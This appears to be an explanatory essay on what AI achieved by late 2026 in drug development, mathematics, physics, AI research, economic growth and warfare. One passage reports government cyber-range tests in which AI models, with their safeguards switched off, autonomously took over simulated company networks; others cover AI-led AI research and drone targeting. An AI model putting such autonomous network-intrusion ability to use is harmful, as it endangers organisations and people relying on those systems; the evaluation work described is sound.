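Drugs that slow ageing would be even harder to test. If researchers had to count deaths, it would take years to show that even a very effective drug worked. An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years. Suppose a drug halved the speed of ageing. After one year, patients taking it would have aged six months less than those who weren't, and their risk of dying would be only about 4 per cent lower. To detect that difference, a trial would need nearly 17,000 deaths, which means following well over a million people in their early sixties for a year. After eight years, the risk would be 29 per cent lower, and a trial of ordinary size could detect the difference.

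Trials can finish sooner if they use a surrogate endpoint, an early measure that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about, as blood pressure predicts strokes. Amodei says reliable markers of ageing may be what the field needs most. But to trust a marker, researchers must show that drugs which improve it also lengthen life, and that takes long trials or good records from old ones. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to qualify bone density as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials. She says scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process delayed it more than any gap in the science did.

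Trial length also affects which treatments companies try to develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research which estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment in it by 7 to 23 per cent. Better AI could therefore lead to many new drugs for diseases that need only short trials, while diseases that need long ones fall further behind.

### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

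In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to reduce animal testing, beginning with antibody drugs. RAPS's *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* reports that specialists saw an impact within a year but expected it to be hard to scale up the alternatives and get other countries to accept them. In September 2026 the agency issued a rule clarifying that companies can use non-animal methods, where appropriate, to test safety before human trials (FDA, 2026). Rise for Animals' *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock It In* (2026) explains that the rule replaces "animal tests" with "nonclinical tests", wording Congress adopted in December 2022.

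In June 2026, the US government also announced Operation Trialblazer, a set of clinical trial reforms. FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) lists actions for early and late trials. The best-known is a pilot programme to speed up permission for a drug's first human trial. Qualified outside institutions would help companies write and review their trial plans, according to RAPS's *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development*. Wu's *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (2026) reports that the pilot began in September.

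In *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays*, Bilodeau (2026) questioned whether the reforms would be enough for the United States to catch up with China. Teslo would prefer Australia's system, in which an ethics committee approves most early trials and the company only has to notify the regulator. Industry leaders told her that Australian sites start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as American ones.

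Reforming the early stages of drug development would directly save a modest amount of time. Eliminating the year of safety tests before human trials and halving Phase 1 would shorten the 12-year path to 10.25 years. The indirect benefit could be larger, because more early trials would produce the human data that AI needs to predict which drugs work.

### What forecasters expect

In a 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of US sales of newly approved drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040. The median expert said 25 per cent. A quarter of the experts said 10 per cent or less, and another quarter said at least 50 per cent. Superforecasters, who are usually more cautious than the experts about AI, said 45 per cent. These figures don't show whether patients will get more drugs or get them sooner.

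Forecasts of the number of new drugs are conservative. The IQVIA Institute expects companies to launch 70 to 80 a year worldwide over the next five years, compared with 79 in 2025. This is unsurprising because nearly all the drugs that will arrive by 2030 are already in trials. Metaculus' *How many drugs will be approved by the FDA in 2035?* (2020), an online forecasting question, has a median forecast of 69 approvals, compared with about 50 a year recently. Only 19 people have answered it, some perhaps years ago, and the middle half of the forecast runs from 42 to 116. Even the top of that range is little more than double the recent yearly number.

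### Better care with existing drugs

AI can also help patients by getting existing treatments to the right people, which avoids the 12-year wait. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80 per cent of the time, against 47 per cent for the physicians.

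The gap on ordinary cases matters more for public health, because few patients have a disease unusual enough to appear in a journal. But in a simulated case, anyone who asks the right question gets the answer, while real patients forget symptoms, refuse tests and fail to come back. The study also measured correct diagnoses rather than recoveries, and a correct diagnosis helps most when a good treatment exists.

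AI has also begun to prescribe. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

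Acne creams carry little risk, so the pilot will be a poor guide to whether AI can safely treat serious illness. The potential benefit is much larger where doctors are scarce. The World Health Organization estimates that 10.8 million people fell ill with tuberculosis in 2023, and health services reported diagnosing only 8.2 million. Existing drugs can cure the disease, but many of the others needed both a diagnosis and a clinic with the drugs in stock.

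## Could other research or ordinary work matter more than medicine?

AI's most impressive results of 2026 came in mathematics rather than medicine, partly because a proof only needs checking, while a new drug needs years of human trials. Some economists expect AI to have its largest effects outside research, in the ordinary work that most people do.

### Famous problems that AI solved in 2026

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing has about 2n such pairs. Erdős found arrangements that do slightly better and conjectured that none does much better. A textbook quoted by OpenAI (2026) calls the question "possibly the best known (and simplest to explain) problem in combinatorial geometry".

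In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had expected the maximum to exceed n only by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. The model proved that, for some fixed ε above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, the paper lists no human authors, although one person ran the model and two others checked the proof. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American the proof was the only interesting result AI had yet produced autonomously.

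Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) mentions a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof, which OpenAI released in September, shows that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. This was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. In 2022 Fortnow thought an AI that could fill in the details of his own proofs was a long way off. He now writes that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself.

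The Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, dates from 1859 and concerns the prime numbers. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and a known formula estimates how many lie below any number x. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error is never much larger than the square root of x, so the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be. Yates (2026) reports in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found by working with Claude.

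Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Someone reading a line a second without a break would need more than six months to get through it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which belongs to Lean's standard mathematical library.
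- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
- Several separate programs checked the proof itself. Two of them come with their own mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false one.

Nobody yet understands the whole argument for the Riemann Hypothesis. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects mathematicians to take years to extract the ideas. Experts have already extracted the ideas from an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The amount of human help varies widely. Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas OpenAI got most of the 377 results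 it released in October from a single prompt.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Computer scientists have also had a shock. The problem 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables. With n variables there are 2^n choices, so each extra variable doubles the work of trying them all. Cleverer methods reduce the work to 2^(cn) for some c below 1, which still grows exponentially. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, was that no method could avoid exponential growth.

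In October 2026 OpenAI's model found a method that does. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time as roughly 2 to the power of n log log n / √(log n), an exponent that grows more slowly than n. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard. Those arguments no longer work, though the problems may still be hard.

The discovery has no practical use so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than the about 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. The method also doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

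A day after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented another refutation, found by an internal Claude model. If OpenAI had never tried, the world would have had the result almost as soon. In the terms of MacAskill and colleagues, the discovery was significant for computer science, but OpenAI's contribution, like Edison's, had a contingency close to zero.

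None of these results has changed life outside universities much. Even the Riemann hypothesis is unlikely to do so quickly, because most mathematicians already believed it and had worked out many of its consequences. Discoveries in cryptography are an exception. The better argument for mathematics is that the same abilities could help in fields that affect people more directly, most obviously physics.

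### Physics problems and physics projects

In February 2025, AI models could not solve most of the research-level problems in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025). Twenty months later, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in many branches of theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist in a neighbouring specialty much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and programming tools, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3.

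The only problem it failed asks for an equation that would produce a given curve. Chandra and colleagues first marked several of its other answers wrong, but the specialists then found errors in their own solutions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Each model took the test only once, so a gap of three problems could be luck.

Chandra and colleagues nevertheless report no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by AI working alone. The problems they describe were "turn-the-crank" exercises, in which a known technique extends a known result. A physicist also has to build theories, choose a question worth asking and turn it into a calculation. If the calculation proves too hard, a good physicist finds an easier question that is just as interesting. In their experience, current AI is poor at this, and when asked for new problems it concentrates on details that people find dull. They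 present these observations as impressions, not measurements.

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested AI on work closer to a physicist's whole job. Forty-two physicists turned their own past projects into 56 tasks. The AI received a short brief of the kind a senior scientist might give a new team member, and had to read the literature, choose a method, do the research and write a paper. To pass, it needed the right numerical results and a paper that met every essential requirement the physicist had set. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 46 of 168 attempts, or 27 per cent. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved 98 per cent of the isolated calculations, passed 23 per cent.

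In a study by You and colleagues, a lack of physics knowledge was rarely the main cause of GPT-6 Astra's failures. Careless reasoning contributed to 48 per cent of them and poor intuition to 34 per cent. The AI commonly checked its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the check could not reveal the mistake.

The pass rates are low, but the tasks were demanding. The original projects took about 270 days on average, and the AI had ten hours for each. An AI that could complete a quarter of such projects overnight would transform a laboratory, provided that someone could tell which results were correct.

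### Why proofs came before materials

AI has advanced sooner in some fields than in others, probably mostly because answers in those fields are much easier to check. In training, a model attempts a problem many times, a program grades the attempts, and developers adjust the model to make successful attempts more likely. In mathematics, for example, the Lean proof checker should reject any invalid proof.

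Easy checking also helps after training. If each attempt at a proof has a one in 1,000 chance of being right, 5,000 independent attempts will include at least one correct proof 99 per cent of the time. This is useful only if someone can find a correct one. A computer can do that by checking each proof, but in a laboratory it would mean running 5,000 experiments.

In materials science, AI can predict new materials much faster than a laboratory can make them. In 2023 Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind used an AI system called GNoME to predict about 380,000 new stable crystals, some of which might make better batteries or computer chips. That same year, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley called the A-Lab tried to make 58 predicted materials in 17 days, and its researchers reported success with 41. At that pace, one such laboratory would need about 300 years to try all of GNoME's crystals.

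Even the reported successes were uncertain. Josh Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the A-Lab's data and concluded that it had made no new materials, partly because the X-ray analysis had mistaken some known compounds for new ones. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri (2024) examined GNoME's predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Robotic laboratories have improved since then, but a new material must still be made, measured and tested in a product, so materials research is more like medicine than mathematics.

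### More papers on fewer topics

The best evidence on how AI affects science as a whole concerns what scientists publish. Qianyue Hao and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), used 41 million papers to compare natural scientists who use AI with those who do not. The AI users published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.6 per cent narrower range of topics, and scientists engaged 22 per cent less with one another's follow-up work.

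The threefold difference almost certainly overstates what AI does for a given scientist, because ambitious and well-funded researchers are more likely to adopt it. The narrowing is easier to believe, because AI works best where data are plentiful, which tends to be where many scientists have already worked. Mohnen and Gans found something similar for experimental protein structures, though Sun and colleagues found the reverse.

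Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) found that after scientists began writing with language models, their output of preprints rose by about a third on arXiv, which is used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, and by more than half on sites for biology and social science. They also found that polished prose, once a sign of a good paper, had become a sign of a weaker one among papers written with AI.

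The number of papers is therefore a poor measure of how much knowledge has grown. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) expects AI to add to an existing glut of papers in theoretical computer science. He recommends guidelines from a group of professors who want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

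The famous claim that AI helped an industrial laboratory discover 44 per cent more materials should be left out of the discussion. It comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024). In 2025 MIT, where the paper's author had been a doctoral student, said it had no confidence in the data.

### AI that improves AI

AI research may be the most important science for AI to speed up, because its product is better AI. Suppose AI systems find a way to train a model with half the computing power. Their developers can then train a better model or run twice as many copies to look for the next improvement. If each round makes the next one faster, progress in AI could accelerate sharply without new chips.

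In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. The exact figure should be treated with caution because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind it, but such a large change in six months probably reflects a real increase.

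The effect on speed could still be small. If Claude's 26 per cent took no time and people did the rest at their old pace, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35 times. A much larger speed-up would require Claude to lead far more of the work.

Even fully automating AI research might not produce runaway progress, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Epoch AI had estimated that if research effort were all that mattered, runaway progress from better software alone would be about as likely as not. Erdil and Barnett think it much less likely, because effort probably cannot replace experiments. They note that the computing power used for experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing three- to fourfold a year, faster than in other kinds of software. They accept that this shows that experiments matter but not how much.

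The disagreement is about a quantity that economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A standard formula for the speed of research is

Y = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here L is research effort and C is computing power, both set to 1 at today's levels. The equal weights are an assumption. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × C. The table shows how much faster research would go if effort grew and computing power did not.

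| σ | 10 times the effort | 1,000 times | Unlimited effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 1.0 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 1.5 | 3.9 | 166 | No limit |

Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers would speed up progress only fivefold until somebody built more chips. At a value of 1 or more, the number of chips would not put a fixed limit on the speedup.

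Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argued in 2025 that factories are a poor guide. Better researchers can learn more from smaller experiments and abandon failing ones early, and each gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ with data from four AI companies. Research effort easily replaced computing power in one version of their analysis, but hardly replaced it at all in another that allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier. The value of σ, which matters a great deal, is therefore still unknown.

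If the loop turns out to be powerful, AI research will not really be a rival to medicine, because the improved AI will be used in medicine, office work and the military, and could speed up all three at once.

### The argument for ordinary work

Erdil and Barnett think that people exaggerate the importance of research of every kind. They cite US labour productivity, the value a worker produces in an hour, which grew by about 1.9 per cent a year from 1988 to 2022. About half of that growth came from giving workers more and better equipment. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the growth that extra labour and equipment do not explain. US government statisticians attribute 0.2 points of this to private R&D. Erdil and Barnett add 0.2 for public R&D, bringing the contribution of R&D to 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or about 20 per cent. Better management, learning on the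 job and the spread of existing ideas account for much of the rest.

Erdil and Barnett then compare what would happen if AI expanded the workforce with what would happen if it expanded R&D. In the United States, output rises by about 0.6 per cent when labour rises by 1 per cent and everything else stays the same. Economists call this figure the output elasticity of labour. If AI doubled the effective workforce, output would therefore be multiplied by 2^0.6, a rise of 52 per cent, even before companies bought any extra equipment. Erdil and Barnett put the elasticity for R&D at about a fifth as much, or 0.12, so doubling R&D would raise output by only 9 per cent.

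This comparison is correct but slightly misleading, because doubling the ordinary workforce takes far more AI than doubling the research workforce. By their own estimate, the country spends 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour in research. If AI supplied enough workers to expand the ordinary workforce by 1 per cent, output would rise by 0.6 per cent. The same AI workers would expand the research workforce by 20 per cent and multiply output by 1.2^0.12, a rise of about 2.2 per cent. The true gap is smaller, since research also needs laboratories and its benefits take years, but the first AI workers would probably do more good in research.

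That advantage would shrink as more of them moved into research. With elasticities of 0.6 and 0.12, output is highest when one in six workers is in research, compared with about one in twenty now. On these numbers, society should move AI into research faster than into other work but still use most of it elsewhere. Companies may put less AI into research than that because, as Erdil and Barnett note, most of the benefit of research goes to people who don't pay for it.

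Their other argument is that research is harder to automate than it looks. They took 14 tasks that a US government database lists for medical scientists and guessed which ones need only abstract reasoning, meaning language, logic and mathematics. Six did, including writing papers and applying for grants. The other eight included preparing tissue samples, operating electron microscopes and planning studies of disease. Only one of the five most important tasks was among the first six. They argue that an AI able to do all 14 could already do most other people's jobs.

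The argument also applies to medicine. Much of the work in long human trials, such as recruiting patients, manufacturing doses and handling paperwork, is not research of the kind Amodei's virtual biologist does. Erdil and Barnett may well be right that automating ordinary work would do more to bring treatments to patients than automating discovery alone.

### Is research undercounted?

The 20 per cent figure probably understates R&D's contribution. Companies buy new equipment largely because research has made it better, so R&D caused some of the growth attributed to equipment. In the standard theory of long-run growth, dividing productivity growth by labour's share of output adds in the investment that productivity growth attracts. Dividing 0.4 points by 0.6 gives 0.67 points, which is 35 per cent of the total.

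R&D's share could be higher still, because management methods and learning on the job often spread ideas that came from research. If R&D were behind all 0.8 points of total factor productivity growth, its share would be 70 per cent by the same calculation. Erdil and Barnett regard that assumption as unsupported. They add that Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) make the assumption, yet even their estimates imply an R&D elasticity of about 0.3, half that of labour.

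Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers (2020) compared the value of economic growth with everything that society spends on innovation. Even with cautious assumptions, they found it hard to get an average return below $4 for each dollar spent. The return could exceed $20 if they included health benefits or gains to other countries. This supports spending more on research, but it doesn't refute Erdil and Barnett, who accept that research has large benefits for others.

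A more serious objection is that AI research could compound. These numbers describe an economy in which research has never been able to produce more researchers. If AI research did so, its past share of growth would be a poor guide to its future importance, so much depends on the unknown value of σ. The numbers also leave out national power. A government might gain more from automated research on chips and weapons than from a larger economy.

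### Has AI automated ordinary jobs first?

In 2025, Erdil and Barnett predicted that AI would automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it could fully take over research, and that several disruptive waves of automation would come before AI transformed science or medicine. The events of 2026 can begin to test this forecast.

So far, AI seems to have had a clearer effect on research in the most abstract fields than on ordinary work. It has settled questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for generations, but its effect on the wider economy is hard to see. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, close to the average annual rise since 1988. Most US businesses were still not using AI.

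Ordinary work shows some signs of disruption, but they are patchy. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) used payroll records to study jobs that AI can do relatively well, such as programming and customer service. They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in those jobs had fallen by 13 per cent relative to jobs less exposed to AI. Employment among older workers in the same jobs had not fallen similarly.

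Several features of AI research help explain why its automation began early. Its workers are expensive, so replacing them saves more money. Programs can test much of the researchers' work. One brilliant idea can make up for many failures, which is not true in surgery or air traffic control. Few regulations require a human to do the work, and the companies that build AI know this job better than any other.

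Erdil and Barnett could reply that none of this contradicts what they wrote. They always expected abstract reasoning to be the easy part, and proving theorems is almost entirely abstract reasoning. AI has not fully taken over research in any field, since Alpöge had to guide Claude for months and the best model fails about three-quarters of whole physics projects. So their forecast is still open, but it has become less useful. AI has transformed mathematics without fully automating mathematicians' work, and it might do the same to other sciences long before it can operate an electron microscope.

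### How much growth economists expect

Erdil and Barnett think broad automation could eventually make the economy grow ten times as fast as it does today, or faster. Many economists expect a far smaller increase.

Daron Acemoglu made one of the lowest estimates of AI's effect on productivity in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He assumed that within ten years companies could profitably use AI for 4.6 per cent of all tasks, weighted by their economic value, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by an average of 14.4 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66 per cent over the decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) put other estimates into the same framework and got a median gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times as much. Acemoglu's inputs came from studies of early chatbots and image recognition, so they are a weak guide to systems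 that can now work alone for hours.

Charles Jones accepts that AI will keep improving quickly but still expects modest economic growth for a decade or two, according to a summary of his 2026 *Journal of Economic Perspectives* article on Conversable Economist, a blog by the journal's managing editor. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, and the arrival of electricity, antibiotics and the internet did not change that long-run rate. A desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner's productivity has not risen in proportion.

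Jones's explanation is that an economy is only as strong as its weak links. If all software became free, for example, the direct saving would be limited, because software is only about 2 per cent of the US economy. In one illustrative calculation, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by only 19 per cent. Spread over 20 years, that would add about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth.

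The 19 per cent figure depends on how well cognitive labour can substitute for land, energy and physical work. The formula for AI research gives the same result here if L is cognitive labour, C is everything else and σ is 0.2. With σ at 0.5, unlimited cognitive labour would double output, and at 0.7 it would multiply output by five. Jones's general point is persuasive, but the number is too sensitive to σ to treat as a prediction. It also leaves out robots, which could strengthen some of the weakest links.

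The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects 5 per cent growth in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, which falls between the extremes. At that rate an economy doubles in about 14 years, compared with 35 years at 2 per cent.

If Jones is right, medicine becomes more important relative to other uses, because GDP records very little of the value of better health. A retired woman who lives another ten years in good health adds to GDP mainly through what she buys, and a cheap pill that replaces an expensive operation may reduce it. Economists value longer lives at trillions of dollars, but growth figures don't include that value. Jones raises the possibility that AI's contribution to health will matter more to people than its contribution to growth. Many would surely give up a 19 per cent rise in income for a few more decades of healthy life, though they would find it harder to give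 up an income five times today's.

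## How does AI change military power, and how quickly?

Growth figures do not measure military power or health. In 2026 AI helped the United States strike Iran at great speed and helped Ukrainian drones get past Russian jamming. It has not yet decided the outcome of a war, and the history of electricity suggests that AI's largest military effects will take decades to arrive.

### Finding targets in Iran

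The main American AI system for finding targets is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to mark things officers may want to attack. The Pentagon made Maven a permanent programme in March 2026, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), and the system supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

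O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February, and 13,000 within a month. These counts don't show how much AI added, because the pace of an air campaign also depends on aircraft, missiles and years of earlier spying. Emelia Probasco (2024) of Georgetown University came closer to measuring AI's own contribution when she reported that, in exercises, a US Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people for targeting work that had occupied some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That is a rough comparison, not a controlled test, but even a much smaller saving in staff would be large.

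Faster targeting did not win the war. In July, the American commander in the region reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly run out of targets on their list. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Finding targets no longer limited the campaign, and Maven could not identify which strikes would make Iran give in.

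On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. News reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so AI's part in the error is unknown.

Supporters of Maven say that it makes strikes more precise. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, looked for evidence of this in Somalia, where American forces introduced the software in December 2017, and found that harm to civilians had increased. This doesn't show that AI caused the increase, because the US government had loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year and keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted. Because of that secrecy, there is also no public evidence that Maven makes strikes more precise.

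### What AI adds to cheap drones

Drones have had a larger measured effect on the war in Ukraine than AI has. In *Army of Drones Bonus program delivers results*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted 819,737 strikes confirmed on video in 2025. *Defence Forces have struck more than 800,000 enemy targets with drones* (2026) reports that the count for 2026 had passed 800,000 by June and the defence minister credited drones with over 90 per cent of hits on the enemy. The ministry rewards units for confirmed hits, which gives them a reason to film their strikes and perhaps to exaggerate them.

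Human pilots still fly most of the drones by remote control, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out. AI mostly helps with the end of the flight, when jamming is likely to cut the radio link. In the ministry's account, reported in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), an operator flies the drone to the target area, and an onboard computer then takes over. The computer finds the drone's position by matching the ground below against stored images, looks for the target through a camera and steers the final approach without satellite navigation.

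*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated that autonomous guidance raises a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, 15 and 75 per cent, a unit would need about 1.3 drones per hit instead of 6.7, or four-fifths fewer.

But the saving depends heavily on the hit rate without AI. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who flew with a Ukrainian drone team until early 2025, reported that 43 per cent of its sorties hit the target, using ordinary drones. At that rate, a unit would need 2.3 drones per hit, and the same guidance would cut that number by a little over two-fifths. Jajcay's team also turned down missions when it expected jamming, and AI might have let it fly some of those.

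AI is not the only way to beat jamming. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that AI drones struggled in 2024 and early 2025, while the Russian and Ukrainian armies turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. Russian guided bombs also became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reports that analysts attribute the improvement to better satellite navigation.

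AI matters more at distances that a cable cannot reach. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI guidance spread through short-range drones from 2025 and, in 2026, through drones that attack supply lines up to about 150 miles behind the front. One of these, the Hornet, has a range of more than 200 kilometres. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used over 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of their strikes relied on AI. By comparison, *How Ukrainian Drones Are Choking Russia's Logistics* (The Ukrainian Week, 2026) reports just over 1,000 confirmed mid-range strikes in the year to June. The two figures cover different periods, so they don't give a hit rate, but they show how far drone launches can outnumber confirmed strikes.

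Other figures come from officials and manufacturers. The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) quotes Danylo Tsvok, who heads Ukraine's military AI centre, as saying that AI detects roughly 70 per cent of enemy equipment in battlefield video, in about 2.2 seconds. He did not say how often it mistakes something else for enemy equipment. Some early AI guidance systems did not work well, and Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company sells AI guidance modules, told the magazine that the industry still needs standard tests of how well such systems work in battle.

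Russia is fitting AI to its own strike drones, so part of Ukraine's advantage may not last. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* notes that unmanned systems are not necessarily autonomous, citing a CSIS finding that no system in Ukraine independently found, selected and attacked targets. The Hornet has since come close to doing so, with software that can detect, track and attack a target by itself.

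Defence budgets also mix AI with drones. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, about 1.4 per cent of its total request of $961.6 billion. Of this $13.4 billion, $9.4 billion was for aerial drones and only $1.2 billion was for software and for making different systems work together. The $13.4 billion is therefore a poor measure of how much the Pentagon spends on AI.

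### Breaking into computer networks

Armed forces and spy agencies also attack computer networks, to steal secrets or shut down an enemy's equipment. AI's progress at this has been much easier to measure than its progress on the battlefield. The British government's AI Security Institute builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can take them over. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to take over a small, weakly defended simulated network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

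The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security and no deliberate way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took it over without human help in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

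The conditions favoured the models. The institute had turned off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions, no security staff were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A real army or power company would have people trying to detect and expel an intruder. But a hostile government with its own model could also turn off the safeguards, and many organisations have no one watching their networks at night.

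Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of the change surprised even the institute that ran the test. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency told organisations to reassess their resilience now. The institute also tracks the length of the cybersecurity tasks that the best models complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier it had estimated a doubling every eight months, or almost threefold growth a year.

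### Why electricity took decades to change armies

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe think that people who study military AI pay too much attention to single weapons. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, compare AI with electricity instead of nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers. They argue that a general-purpose technology causes a "general-purpose military transformation", which has three features:

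- Its effects are broad. Many improvements in communications, supply, intelligence and weapons add up, and few of them look decisive alone.
- Some of its effects are indirect. The technology makes civilian industry more productive, and more productive industry can make more and better arms.
- Its largest effects are delayed, because armed forces need new skills, new equipment and new ways of working before they can use it fully.

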